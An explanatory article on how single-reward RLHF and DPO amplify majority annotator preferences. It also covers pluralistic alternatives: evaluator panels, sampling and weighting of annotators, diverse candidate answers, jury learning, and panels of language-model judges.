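# Pluralistic alternatives to single-reward RLHF: evaluator panels, multiple reward functions and disagreement-preserving feedback, and why few developers use them

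## How RLHF turns many judgements into one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Pre-training on large amounts of text makes a model good at continuing text, including harmful and useless text. Developers therefore ask people to compare the model's answers, train a second model to predict those comparisons, and adjust the first model until the second gives its answers high scores.

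Annotators who compare answers often disagree, but standard RLHF gives each answer a single score that applies to everyone. Researchers have proposed several ways to preserve more of the disagreement. Developers could assemble a panel of evaluators and record each member's judgement separately, train on the share of votes each answer receives instead of just the winner, or fit several reward functions and choose a rule for combining them. Public evidence suggests that few developers do any of this. How much they lose by not doing so depends on how standard RLHF handles disagreement, which a little algebra can show.

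### From comparisons to a policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. A developer first fine-tunes a pre-trained model on examples of good answers. For each prompt x, the developer then samples two answers from that model and shows them to annotators, who pick the better one. Each choice is a comparison. If several annotators judge the same pair, someone also has to merge their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this as a separate step.

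Next comes the reward model. Often it is the same network with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these numbers to the annotators' choices:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to every answer's reward changes no prediction. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all comparisons.

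The formula has no term for who made the choice. It treats every comparison as a draw from one shared distribution, so a dissenting annotator looks the same as a typical annotator who happened to choose the other way. (Over many answers and annotators with different tastes, the pooled fit behaves like a Borda count, the voting rule that ranks an option by how often it beats the others.)

In the last phase the developer optimises the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution π over answers to a prompt. The objective is

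$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term rewards high-scoring answers. The second, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model π_ref, normally the fine-tuned model of the first step, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging that price: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it has seen, and without the penalty the policy tends to settle on a single high-reward answer. The objective has an exact solution:

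$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each answer's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescaled by Z so that the probabilities sum to one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges this solution to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, and substitutes that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer can then train the policy on the comparisons with one classification loss and no separate reward model, though the optimum is the same.

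### What happens to a 60/40 split

Suppose 100 annotators compare answers A and B to some prompt, and 60 prefer A. The Bradley-Terry formula reproduces that share when the reward gap is ln(60/40) = ln(1.5) = 0.405. Putting the gap into the solution above gives the ratio of the two answers in the trained policy:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times 1.5^{\,1/\beta}$$

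The exponent exaggerates the annotators' preference. With a β of 0.1, their odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth power and become about 58 to 1.

| KL coefficient β | Share of A if the reference model gives A 50% | Share of A if the reference model gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

In the middle column, the reward model has the split right in every row, since a gap of 0.405 converts back into exactly 60%. The policy keeps that split at a β of 1, but at 0.1 it gives the answer that 40 people preferred only about once in sixty tries. So a reward model can record a disagreement accurately and the next stage of training can still remove it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves in general that standard RLHF and DPO both amplify majority preferences in this way. With no KL penalty, the optimal policy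 always gives the majority answer, however small its lead. In an example from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), 51% of annotators prefer one answer and the optimal policy never gives the other.

The right-hand column shows a different problem, the one that worries Xiao and colleagues most. The reference model's biases carry over into the trained policy. At a β of 1, an answer that 60% of annotators prefer makes up only 14% of the policy's output because it started at 10%. As the starting probability approaches 0 or 1, the annotators' views stop affecting the result. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse, and stress that it would occur even with a perfect reward model. (The term is now used more loosely, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) applies it to the case with no KL penalty.) Xiao and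 colleagues also looked for preference collapse in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they sampled two answers per prompt, the reference model's relative preference between them was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's was much more even. They are unsure why, but suspect length, since the probability of a text shrinks with every added word.

The proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over answers, which makes the optimal policy match the reward model's own distribution. The plain version made OPT-1.3B's output far less fluent. Its perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text, was 2,344, against about 7 for standard RLHF. A second version keeps the KL penalty for answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. On Llama-2-7B, it cut the mismatch between policy and reward model from 2.23 to 1.57, while perplexity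 rose from 4.82 to 5.64. That is a real improvement for a modest loss of fluency, but matching the reward model more closely doesn't help annotators if the reward model misrepresents their preferences.

The reward model may well misread the annotators' judgements. If the developer takes a majority vote before training, a 60/40 split in favour of A is recorded as a plain win for A, and the disagreement is lost before the reward model is trained. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that even reward models trained on every annotator's label scored the answers in contested pairs about as far apart as those in agreed pairs. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) likewise traces the harm to minority groups to the reward-learning stage, though it rests on controlled preference data and its conclusions may not carry over to production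 systems.

The example also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, whereas developers can stop early. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the distortion, but point out that training still aims at the wrong target.

There are two reasons not to simply set β to 1. First, the KL penalty both spreads the policy's probability over many answers and ties the policy to the reference model, so raising β to protect a minority view also produces a model that learns less from all the annotators. *Diverse Preference Learning* proposes a separate coefficient for each effect. Second, one coefficient normally covers every prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for the date of a battle, and 60 annotators pick the answer with the right date while 40 miss the error in the other. A policy that preserves this split gives the wrong date 40% of the time, so in this case the developer wants sharpening.

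### Error, ambiguity and values

Whether training should preserve a disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. Some annotators make mistakes, such as overlooking a false claim or clicking the wrong button. Sometimes the task is unclear, and two careful people answer different questions. In other cases, people understand the question and see the same facts but want different things because their values differ.

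Zhang and colleagues estimated how common each of these is. In two datasets of human comparisons, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each), they identified the pairs on which annotators preferred different answers, excluding cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and coded the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair. Errors in the answers contributed in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and underspecified prompts in 20% and 22%. For example, one prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt, and either is a fair reading of the request.

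On this evidence, not all disagreement is noise, but the rest is hard to describe as a clash of values. The most common cause was length, at 38% and 44% in the two samples, followed in most cases by formatting. Some of that disagreement reflects ambiguity, because the user never said how much detail they wanted. Some reflects stable personal taste, which a setting or a remembered preference can handle without weighing one group's claims against another's. Disputes over safety refusals, where values most plausibly matter, appeared in 16% of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample. Both datasets consist of everyday requests, and political or moral questions would presumably give different results.

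These kinds of disagreement also have different remedies. More annotators, or more careful ones, reduce error. Clearer instructions, or a model that asks users what they meant, resolve ambiguity. Only differences in values call for pluralism, because they remain after everyone has understood the question and checked their work.

A vote of 60 to 40 looks the same in all three cases. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, suggests one way to tell them apart, which is to look for patterns, since only systematic variation leaves a pattern to learn. An annotator who dissents in the same direction on every question about religion is probably not doing so by accident. This is only a partial test, because a widespread misconception is systematic too. The sources of disagreement also interact, as when two communities read the same ambiguous sentence differently. The test also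 requires records of who judged what, which are lost when the judgements are pooled.

### Three meanings of pluralism

If a difference in values should survive training, developers still have to decide what the model should do with it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims, and most later work has adopted its terms. A question from Wu and Bodhwani's survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), helps compare them: should the city expand car-free streets? Suppose 50% of residents want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep present access.

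**Overton pluralism** means giving the whole range of reasonable views in one answer. The model would set out all three positions on the streets. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it, and a developer may add restrictions such as safety. Someone has to decide which views qualify, and deciding badly produces false balance.

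**Steerable pluralism** means that a model answers faithfully from a perspective someone has specified. If asked to give priority to people with limited mobility, it would reason from that priority throughout. The developer must decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels such as nationality make stereotyped answers more likely.

**Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a stated population would. Over many conversations, the model would favour broad expansion 50% of the time, exemptions 30% and the present rules 20%. This suits a simulated opinion poll but is odd in an adviser, and it reproduces common harmful opinions along with the rest. It also needs a target population, which a general-purpose chatbot does not obviously have.

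Of these, the 60/40 example directly tests only distributional pluralism. If rewards reflected the residents' shares exactly and the three answers were equally likely at the start, a policy with a β of 0.1 would recommend broad expansion 99.4% of the time, which fails that test. Yet a policy that always gives the same answer can still be pluralistic in the Overton sense if that answer describes all three positions. Annotators might even prefer such an answer. Sorensen and colleagues allow that ordinary RLHF could produce Overton pluralism to the extent that people like these answers, though they note that people also tend to like assertive ones. Steerability is separate because it concerns what the model does after an instruction. Evidence of collapse in a model's unprompted answers is therefore weaker evidence against RLHF than it may first appear.

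### Where one default is proper

Many questions do not call for any of the three. A model needs some default behaviour for when neither the user nor the application developer has asked for something else, and on matters of fact the case for a single default is strong. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the public believes. A model should know about it, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half its answers. The advocates of pluralism largely agree. Sorensen and colleagues see less need for pluralism where there is one correct objective, and consider distributional pluralism a poor fit for tightly controlled settings such as customer support. Xiao and colleagues want the policy to match the split in annotators' preferences only on prompts with no single correct answer.

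Coyne gives the most useful account of when a single verdict is enough, because he asks what the annotators are there for. If they stand in for the designers and apply their policy, disagreement is mostly noise and one verdict will usually do. The same can hold when they give evidence about a fact, since if independent judges are each right more often than not, their majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. But if the question is what a community finds offensive, the developer is trying to measure the spread of opinion, and a majority vote discards it. He recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and treating each according to its purpose.

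Safety limits are the harder case because some requests are borderline. A developer that refuses to help with a weapon has no reason to help 10% of the time just because 10% of annotators would have allowed it, and the definitions of Overton and steerable pluralism both allow such limits. But one MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects the idea, the other lists some methods, and the annotators split. A developer could apply a safety rule and train the model to give one answer, or treat the split as a difference in values and keep both, and the vote count doesn't determine which to choose.

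## Recruiting a panel and collecting its comparisons

To tell whether a split vote reflects different values, a developer has to know who cast each vote, and usually needs several people to judge the same answers. The best-known public dataset, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, has only one annotator per prompt, and Anthropic did not release individual annotators' choices (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*).

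An evaluator panel takes more planning. Before collecting comparisons, the developer must decide which population to represent, where to find its members, what to record about them, how many should judge each item, and which answers to show them.

### What the annotators are there to do

Coyne's question about what annotators are there for also bears on whom to recruit. He distinguishes three possible roles.

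A developer may use annotators to apply its own judgement to cases its staff have no time to consider. OpenAI's researchers were open about using annotators this way for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from 2022. They wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A developer with this aim needs people who can predict its verdicts, whether or not they form a representative sample, and it can test them against answers it has labelled itself.

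Developers may also use annotators as sources of factual information, in which case the choice of annotators depends on the fact they want to establish. To learn whether a model has the right dose of a medicine, a developer needs people who know about medicines, even if they are not typical of the population. To learn whether a community finds a phrase offensive, it needs a roughly representative sample of ordinary members of that community. Harm falls between these cases. Coyne draws on the argument that often only people in a particular situation can foresee how a decision will hurt them. A panel meant to identify harms therefore needs variety more than proportional representation, since a group that makes up 1% of the population would get only one seat on a proportional panel of 100.

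Finally, annotators may be representatives with some authority to settle the matter. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, and suggests this role for questions such as whether a model should take a position in a political controversy. The annotators must then be a random or representative selection of the public, and the developer must agree to follow their verdict even if it disagrees. The second condition is much harder to meet. Coyne warns that if a company advertises its panel's authority but keeps the power to overrule it, the company appears to hand over responsibility that it in fact retains.

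By this standard, the members of the panels described below are witnesses. They told researchers what they preferred, and the researchers published the results, which developers could use or ignore.

An annotator's role also affects how a developer should check their work. Testing whether annotators agree with the developer makes sense when they stand in for the developer, but when they are recruited to show what the public thinks, it would remove those with unusual opinions. Zhang, Milli and colleagues avoided this problem when they collected Community Alignment, a large preference dataset from Meta. About 9% of the tasks in the training phase were attention tests in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. For example, a request for a school science essay might come with an essay, a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. Annotators who failed two or more of these tests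 had to leave. The tests catch people who click at random without excluding anyone for uncommon views.

### Whom the panel reaches

The sampling frame is the pool from which a developer draws its panel, and it is nearly always narrower than the population the panel is meant to represent. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that building a preference dataset is much like running a survey and should use survey methods. The developer would define the target population, set quotas for its main groups, recruit through several channels, and record enough about each person to correct imbalances afterwards.

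*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries and living in 38. Of these, 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers recruited participants through the online platform Prolific. They matched their British and American samples to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 separate studies for other countries so that no single region would dominate. In each conversation, participants wrote an opening prompt and rated up to four models' answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Two-thirds of participants' conversations were supposed to concern their values or a controversial subject. Even with this careful recruitment, everyone in PRISM speaks English, and the sample leans White, Western and educated.

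One of PRISM's case studies tests whether the choice of sample matters to people outside it. Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative American sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model would suit the whole population. Small groups were more likely to pick a poor model. They then drew groups of 100 from narrower pools. All-male groups picked models that suited the population less well than mixed groups' choices did. All-white groups picked models that did better on the population's average, so a developer who checked only that average would have judged the all-white panel better, even though its choices left non-white participants worse off.

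No choice of panel pleased everyone. When Americans saw the most popular model alongside three others, they preferred it at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The study shows that the make-up of a panel can change who gets a model they like, even when every panel has 100 members. It examined a choice between finished models, so it does not show how RLHF would have blended these groups' ratings.

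Community Alignment had a larger recruitment budget but still had problems. Zhang, Milli and colleagues hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling company, which they asked to match each country's generative AI users by age, gender, ethnicity and education. The company could invite the right mix of people, but those who took part didn't match it, and in India 69% of annotators were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the annotation tool that they needed help by video call. Every annotator also had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and auditors needed to read the annotators' explanations.

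The researchers responded with a second round of recruitment, then selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. They had to give up on balancing education and never tried to balance politics. The American part of the subset has large imbalances for a panel meant to reveal differences in values. About 77% of its members have completed post-secondary education, and 34% call themselves left-leaning, compared with 15% who call themselves right-leaning.

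Poststratification, the correction that Xu and colleagues recommend, gives more weight to people from underrepresented groups. If over-55s make up 30% of the target population but 10% of the panel, each of them counts three times. This assumes that the over-55s who took part resemble those who didn't, which is doubtful if the ones who stayed away couldn't use the tool. The weighting also magnifies the quirks of a few individuals.

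### What to record about each person

Any weighting requires personal details about the evaluators. The simplest and most useful is an anonymous identifier on every judgement, which is enough to reveal consistent patterns of dissent. The developer has to guess which other characteristics will matter. PRISM records age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence. It lets people describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words because no fixed list fits every culture. It also includes a short statement of each person's values and their instructions for how an AI model should behave.

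The statements of values may be more useful than the demographic fields. Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people about the answers they wanted from chatbots. On everyday prompts, the survey's main value dimensions explained little of the variation between countries, though people within each country differed a great deal. Knowing only that an annotator was Brazilian would have revealed little about which answers they would choose. More detail makes a panel more informative but also makes its members easier to identify, so privacy limits how much detail a developer can collect.

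### How many people should judge each item

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of one group prefers answer A to answer B, to within 10 percentage points and with 95% confidence. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin of error m is

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the true share who prefer A. An even split needs the most raters, so a cautious developer sets p to 0.5 and solves for n:

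$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.10^2} \approx 96$$

Ten groups would take about 960 raters for a single item, where an ordinary pipeline may use one. Even then, if 60% of a group's 96 raters prefer A, the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, so the developer has barely established that A is ahead. Measuring the gap between two groups to within 10 points takes about 192 people in each. The formula accounts only for random sampling error, not for error from leaving people out of the sampling frame.

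Existing datasets are far from these numbers, although they differ in where they put their effort. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the figures for three of them:

| | Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

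(The first version of the paper, from July 2025, describes almost 200,000 comparisons. A second round of collection that autumn brought the total to 233,319.)

At 960 judgements per item, the whole of Community Alignment would cover only about 243 items. Community Alignment instead covers more prompts with fewer judgements each. Ten annotators on one prompt give a margin of error of about 31 points, even before they are divided into groups. The data can therefore show that people disagree about many prompts, but not which groups disagree about a particular one.

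DICES, a dataset Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, was designed to have many people rate each conversation. It includes the raters' demographic details, so a researcher can compare how different groups judged the same conversation. Its drawback is a narrower scope, since the ratings cover whether conversations are safe and not people's general preferences between answers.

The figure of 96 applies to measuring one item on its own, as a developer might do in an evaluation. Training needs fewer judgements per item, because a reward model learns from all its items together. If a group consistently prefers shorter answers, one judgement on each of a thousand different prompts will show it. But with only one judgement per prompt, it is hard to tell whether two people disagree or merely asked different questions. PRISM has this problem because its participants wrote their own prompts. Kirk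 and colleagues partly addressed it by looking for prompts that meant the same thing. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants, for example, asked "Does God exist?" or a close variant. Preferences still differed among people who had asked the same thing.

Statisticians have two standard ways to manage with fewer raters. **Partial pooling** estimates a group's share by combining that group's own votes with those of the whole panel:

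$$\hat{p}_g = w\,p_g + (1-w)\,p_{\text{all}}, \qquad w = \frac{n_g}{n_g + 0.25/\tau^2}$$

Here p_g is the share among the n_g raters from the group, p_all is the share across the panel, and τ measures how far groups typically differ from the panel as a whole (it is the standard deviation of their true shares). The more raters the group has, the more its own votes count. If the panel-wide share is already well known, the number of raters needed for the same 10-point margin falls as follows:

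| Typical difference between a group and the panel (τ) | Raters per group | Raters for ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 96 | 960 |
| 10 points | 71 | 710 |
| 6 points | 27 | 270 |

At a τ of 5 points, the developer would need no raters from the group, because the panel-wide share would already be close enough. The method needs fewer raters because it assumes that groups are fairly alike, and it needs fewer still when they are more alike.

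That assumption is awkward for a pluralistic panel. With a τ of 6 points and 27 raters, w is 0.28, so 72% of the group's estimate comes from the panel as a whole. If a group's real preference is 20 points away from everyone else's, its estimate will be less than 6 points away on average. Partial pooling gives good estimates for most groups but the worst ones for the most unusual group, whose views the developer was already the most likely to miss.

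The other method is to collect many ratings only on contested items. Suppose a developer has 10,000 items and starts with ten raters on each. If 39% are contested, as in MultiPref, and each of those goes to 950 more raters, the total is about 3.8 million judgements. Collecting 960 ratings on every item would take 9.6 million.

This assumes that the first ten raters will reveal which items are contested. If one of ten equal-sized groups unanimously prefers B and everyone else prefers A, ten raters drawn at random will include nobody from that group 35% of the time, and the item will look uncontested. The developer could include one person from each group in the first ten, but then the disagreement would be a single vote, which looks the same as a rater's mistake.

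Picking contested items also changes what the dataset represents. Zhang, Milli and colleagues based the fixed prompts in Community Alignment on the kinds of use that had produced the most disagreement in their earlier survey, so the dataset probably overstates how often people disagree about ordinary requests. But they told the model that drafted these prompts to avoid politics, health, hate speech and several other sensitive subjects. Annotators could still raise these subjects in prompts they wrote themselves, though most of those prompts were used by only one person, and researchers need the fixed prompts to compare many people's judgements.

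### Showing people answers that differ

Even a perfectly recruited panel will teach a reward model little if the answers the panel compares are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that affirms their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If both candidate answers are secular, a religious annotator has to choose on some other ground, such as length or warmth, and the dataset does not record the preference that mattered most to them.

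More annotators don't help, because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Suppose an annotator's reward for an answer is u times its religious content plus v times its warmth. The difference in reward between A and B is then

$$u\,(\text{religious}_A - \text{religious}_B) + v\,(\text{warmth}_A - \text{warmth}_B)$$

If the two answers have the same religious content, the first term is zero whatever u is. A devout annotator and an atheist will therefore produce the same data, even if the panel includes a thousand of each.

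Whether this happens in practice depends on how varied models' answers are, and the survey of 15,000 people was designed partly to find out. YouGov ran it with nationally representative samples of 3,000 in each of the five countries. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", and each participant saw 20 of them. For each prompt, participants chose between four answers. One was the ordinary answer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B model, and the researchers had picked the other three by hand to represent two opposite values and a balance between them.

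Most of the prompts used one of two value dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance. In every country, people's choices were spread widely across both dimensions.

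The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models (a different set from PRISM's 21) and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, almost every model leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. By the researchers' measure, these answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people. Turning up the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably widen the range of values.

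The 41% figure should be read with caution because the main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant chose Llama's ordinary answer. Even though the alternatives were deliberately varied, participants chose that answer 61% of the time in the United States, 51% in France and 35% in India. The researchers excluded these choices because Llama's answer usually leaned the same way as one of the other three, so including it gave people two chances to pick that side. Even with those choices included, a substantial share of people in every country preferred answers nearer the survival end. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

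Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose **negatively correlated sampling** as a remedy, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Developers normally sample each candidate answer independently, so four draws from a model with one strong tendency give four similar answers. The researchers instead used a short instruction asking one model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values", without naming any values. Averaged across models, the share of four-answer sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

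They also tested whether the extra variety helps training. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers: independent samples from Llama, the original answers from PRISM's 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from Llama. In place of human annotators, a GPT-4o judge always chose the answer that best fitted one given value. The researchers then trained models on these choices and had the same judge compare the results with the original model. A score of 50% means that training made no difference. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained first on the preferred answers and then with DPO, the scores were:

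| Value the judge favoured | Independent samples, one model | Independent samples, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

One model given the right instruction beat 21 models sampled in the usual way. Even the values that models already favour became easier to teach, because raters can't express a preference for secular answers when every candidate is secular.

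The gains were less even than the paper's summary suggests. When the researchers showed the 8-billion-parameter model ten examples instead of training it, it scored 43% on survival values with negatively correlated answers, below the 49% it scored with the answers of PRISM's 21 models. Most of the DPO training runs also used a β of 0.05, which let the policy change a lot, and the gains might be smaller at higher settings.

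A bigger limitation is that the judge's preferences were much easier to learn than people's. It applied one value every time, whereas people weigh several things at once and contradict one another. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that similar candidates can prevent a preference from being learned, but weaker evidence that varied candidates are enough to learn a real panel's preferences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also consider the second finding weaker, partly because they tested only these two dimensions.

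In Community Alignment, the first set of answers in each conversation contains three negatively correlated answers and one ordinary one, so annotators can still choose the answer the model would normally give. The three alternatives cover only the variety that Llama produces when asked for diverse values, which may leave out views that are rare in its training data or reduce them to stereotypes. In a small exploratory study before the main survey, the researchers had about 200 people in each country write some of the answers they would have liked to receive. Writing answers takes more of each annotator's time, but it can add answers that no model offered.

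## Juries of modelled annotators and AI judges

A panel's votes cover only the answers its members saw, but during RLHF the policy keeps producing new answers that need scores after the panel has finished voting. An ordinary reward model scores these answers for the whole pool of annotators. A developer who wants to know how particular people would have voted needs a different substitute for the panel, such as a model of each annotator, a group of language models acting as judges, or AI agents that argue on people's behalf.

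### A jury drawn from past annotators

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) modelled how individual annotators rate comments for toxicity. In their dataset, five people had rated each of 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters had also stated their gender, race, age, education and politics, among other things. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, raters disagreed with each other 36% of the time.

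A standard classifier trained on pooled ratings mostly learns the views of whoever was most numerous. Jury learning works as follows:

1. The model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment that nobody has rated before. It represents the comment, the annotator and the annotator's demographic groups as separate lists of numbers, and combines them much as a film recommender combines a film with a viewer. Most annotators rated only about 20 comments, so the group information helps where a person's own record is thin.
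2. The developer specifies who sits on a jury of twelve. A seat might call for a conservative or a Black woman, and the make-up can change with the comment, so that one about women's rights goes to a jury with more women.
3. The software randomly draws annotators from the dataset who fit those seats and predicts how each would rate the new comment. The mean of the twelve predictions is the jury's verdict.
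4. It repeats the draw 100 times and reports the median verdict, so a few badly modelled jurors are unlikely to decide the result.
5. It also shows how each juror voted and what share of the juries would have decided the other way, and can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

On new comments, the model's predictions were off from an individual annotator's rating by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody, was off by 0.90. A version that knew each annotator's groups but not their identity was off by 0.81, so demographic labels accounted for less than a third of the improvement and individuals' past ratings for the rest. Jury learning's error also varied less across groups. It was 0.62 for Asian annotators and 0.65 for Black annotators, compared with 0.83 and 1.12 for the standard classifier.

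An error of 0.61 is still large when one point separates "not toxic" from "slightly toxic". Verdicts are more reliable because errors about different jurors partly cancel. In 550 cases where ten people had rated the same comment, the predicted average missed the real one by 0.27, against 0.41 for the standard classifier. (Ten independent errors of 0.61 would average out to roughly 0.19, so the model probably makes some of the same mistakes about everyone.)

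To test whether the choice of jury matters, the researchers asked 18 online community moderators to compose juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of these juries. They had 2.9 times the original data's share of non-white people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. On average, a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. The original raters had disagreed 46% of the time about the reversed comments and 37% of the time about the others.

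The 13.6% figure doesn't isolate the effect of the jury's make-up, because the comparison also changes the underlying model, and jury learning was more accurate than the standard classifier even when the jurors were the original raters. A cleaner test would use the jury model throughout and compare the moderators' juries with a jury that matches the dataset's proportions.

Gordon and colleagues tested the method only on toxicity ratings, but it could be used for RLHF if it predicted which of two answers each juror would prefer. It needs an identifier for every annotator and a modest number of judgements from each. PRISM and Community Alignment roughly meet that requirement, though both have far fewer annotators than the toxicity data, so there are fewer people whose votes could help predict another annotator's missing judgements.

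A modelled jury can include only the kinds of people who annotated the data. The moderators wanted some combinations of traits that too few annotators had, so the researchers had to drop about 4% of the moderators' juror descriptions. The jurors' opinions are also fixed at the time of annotation, and jurors don't hear one another's arguments. If the developer trains only on the verdict, the jurors' disagreement is lost.

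Gordon and colleagues also warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid taking its own position and to escape blame for unpopular decisions. Coyne's warning about companies that advertise a panel's authority applies more strongly here, because the people on the jury don't know they are voting.

### Panels of language models

Developers increasingly ask a language model to compare answers, which requires no annotator records. A single judge has biases, including a tendency to favour its own writing. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5.

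On three question-answering datasets, the judges decided whether a model's response contained the correct answer. The researchers measured agreement with human annotators by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The panel scored 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The panel cost seven to eight times less, and the gap between its scores and human scores varied less across the models being tested. Part of GPT-4's deficit came from the prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its lowest score from 0.63 to 0.73.

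These questions have right answers. The judges act as sources of factual information, and the case for adding more of them is that independent mistakes cancel. If the errors of k judges have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much statistical information as this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

When ρ is 0, every judge counts in full, and when it is 1, the whole panel counts as one judge. No matter how many judges a developer adds, the panel never counts as more than 1/ρ judges.

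Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Kohli's corresponding figures for human annotators range from 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across the three datasets.

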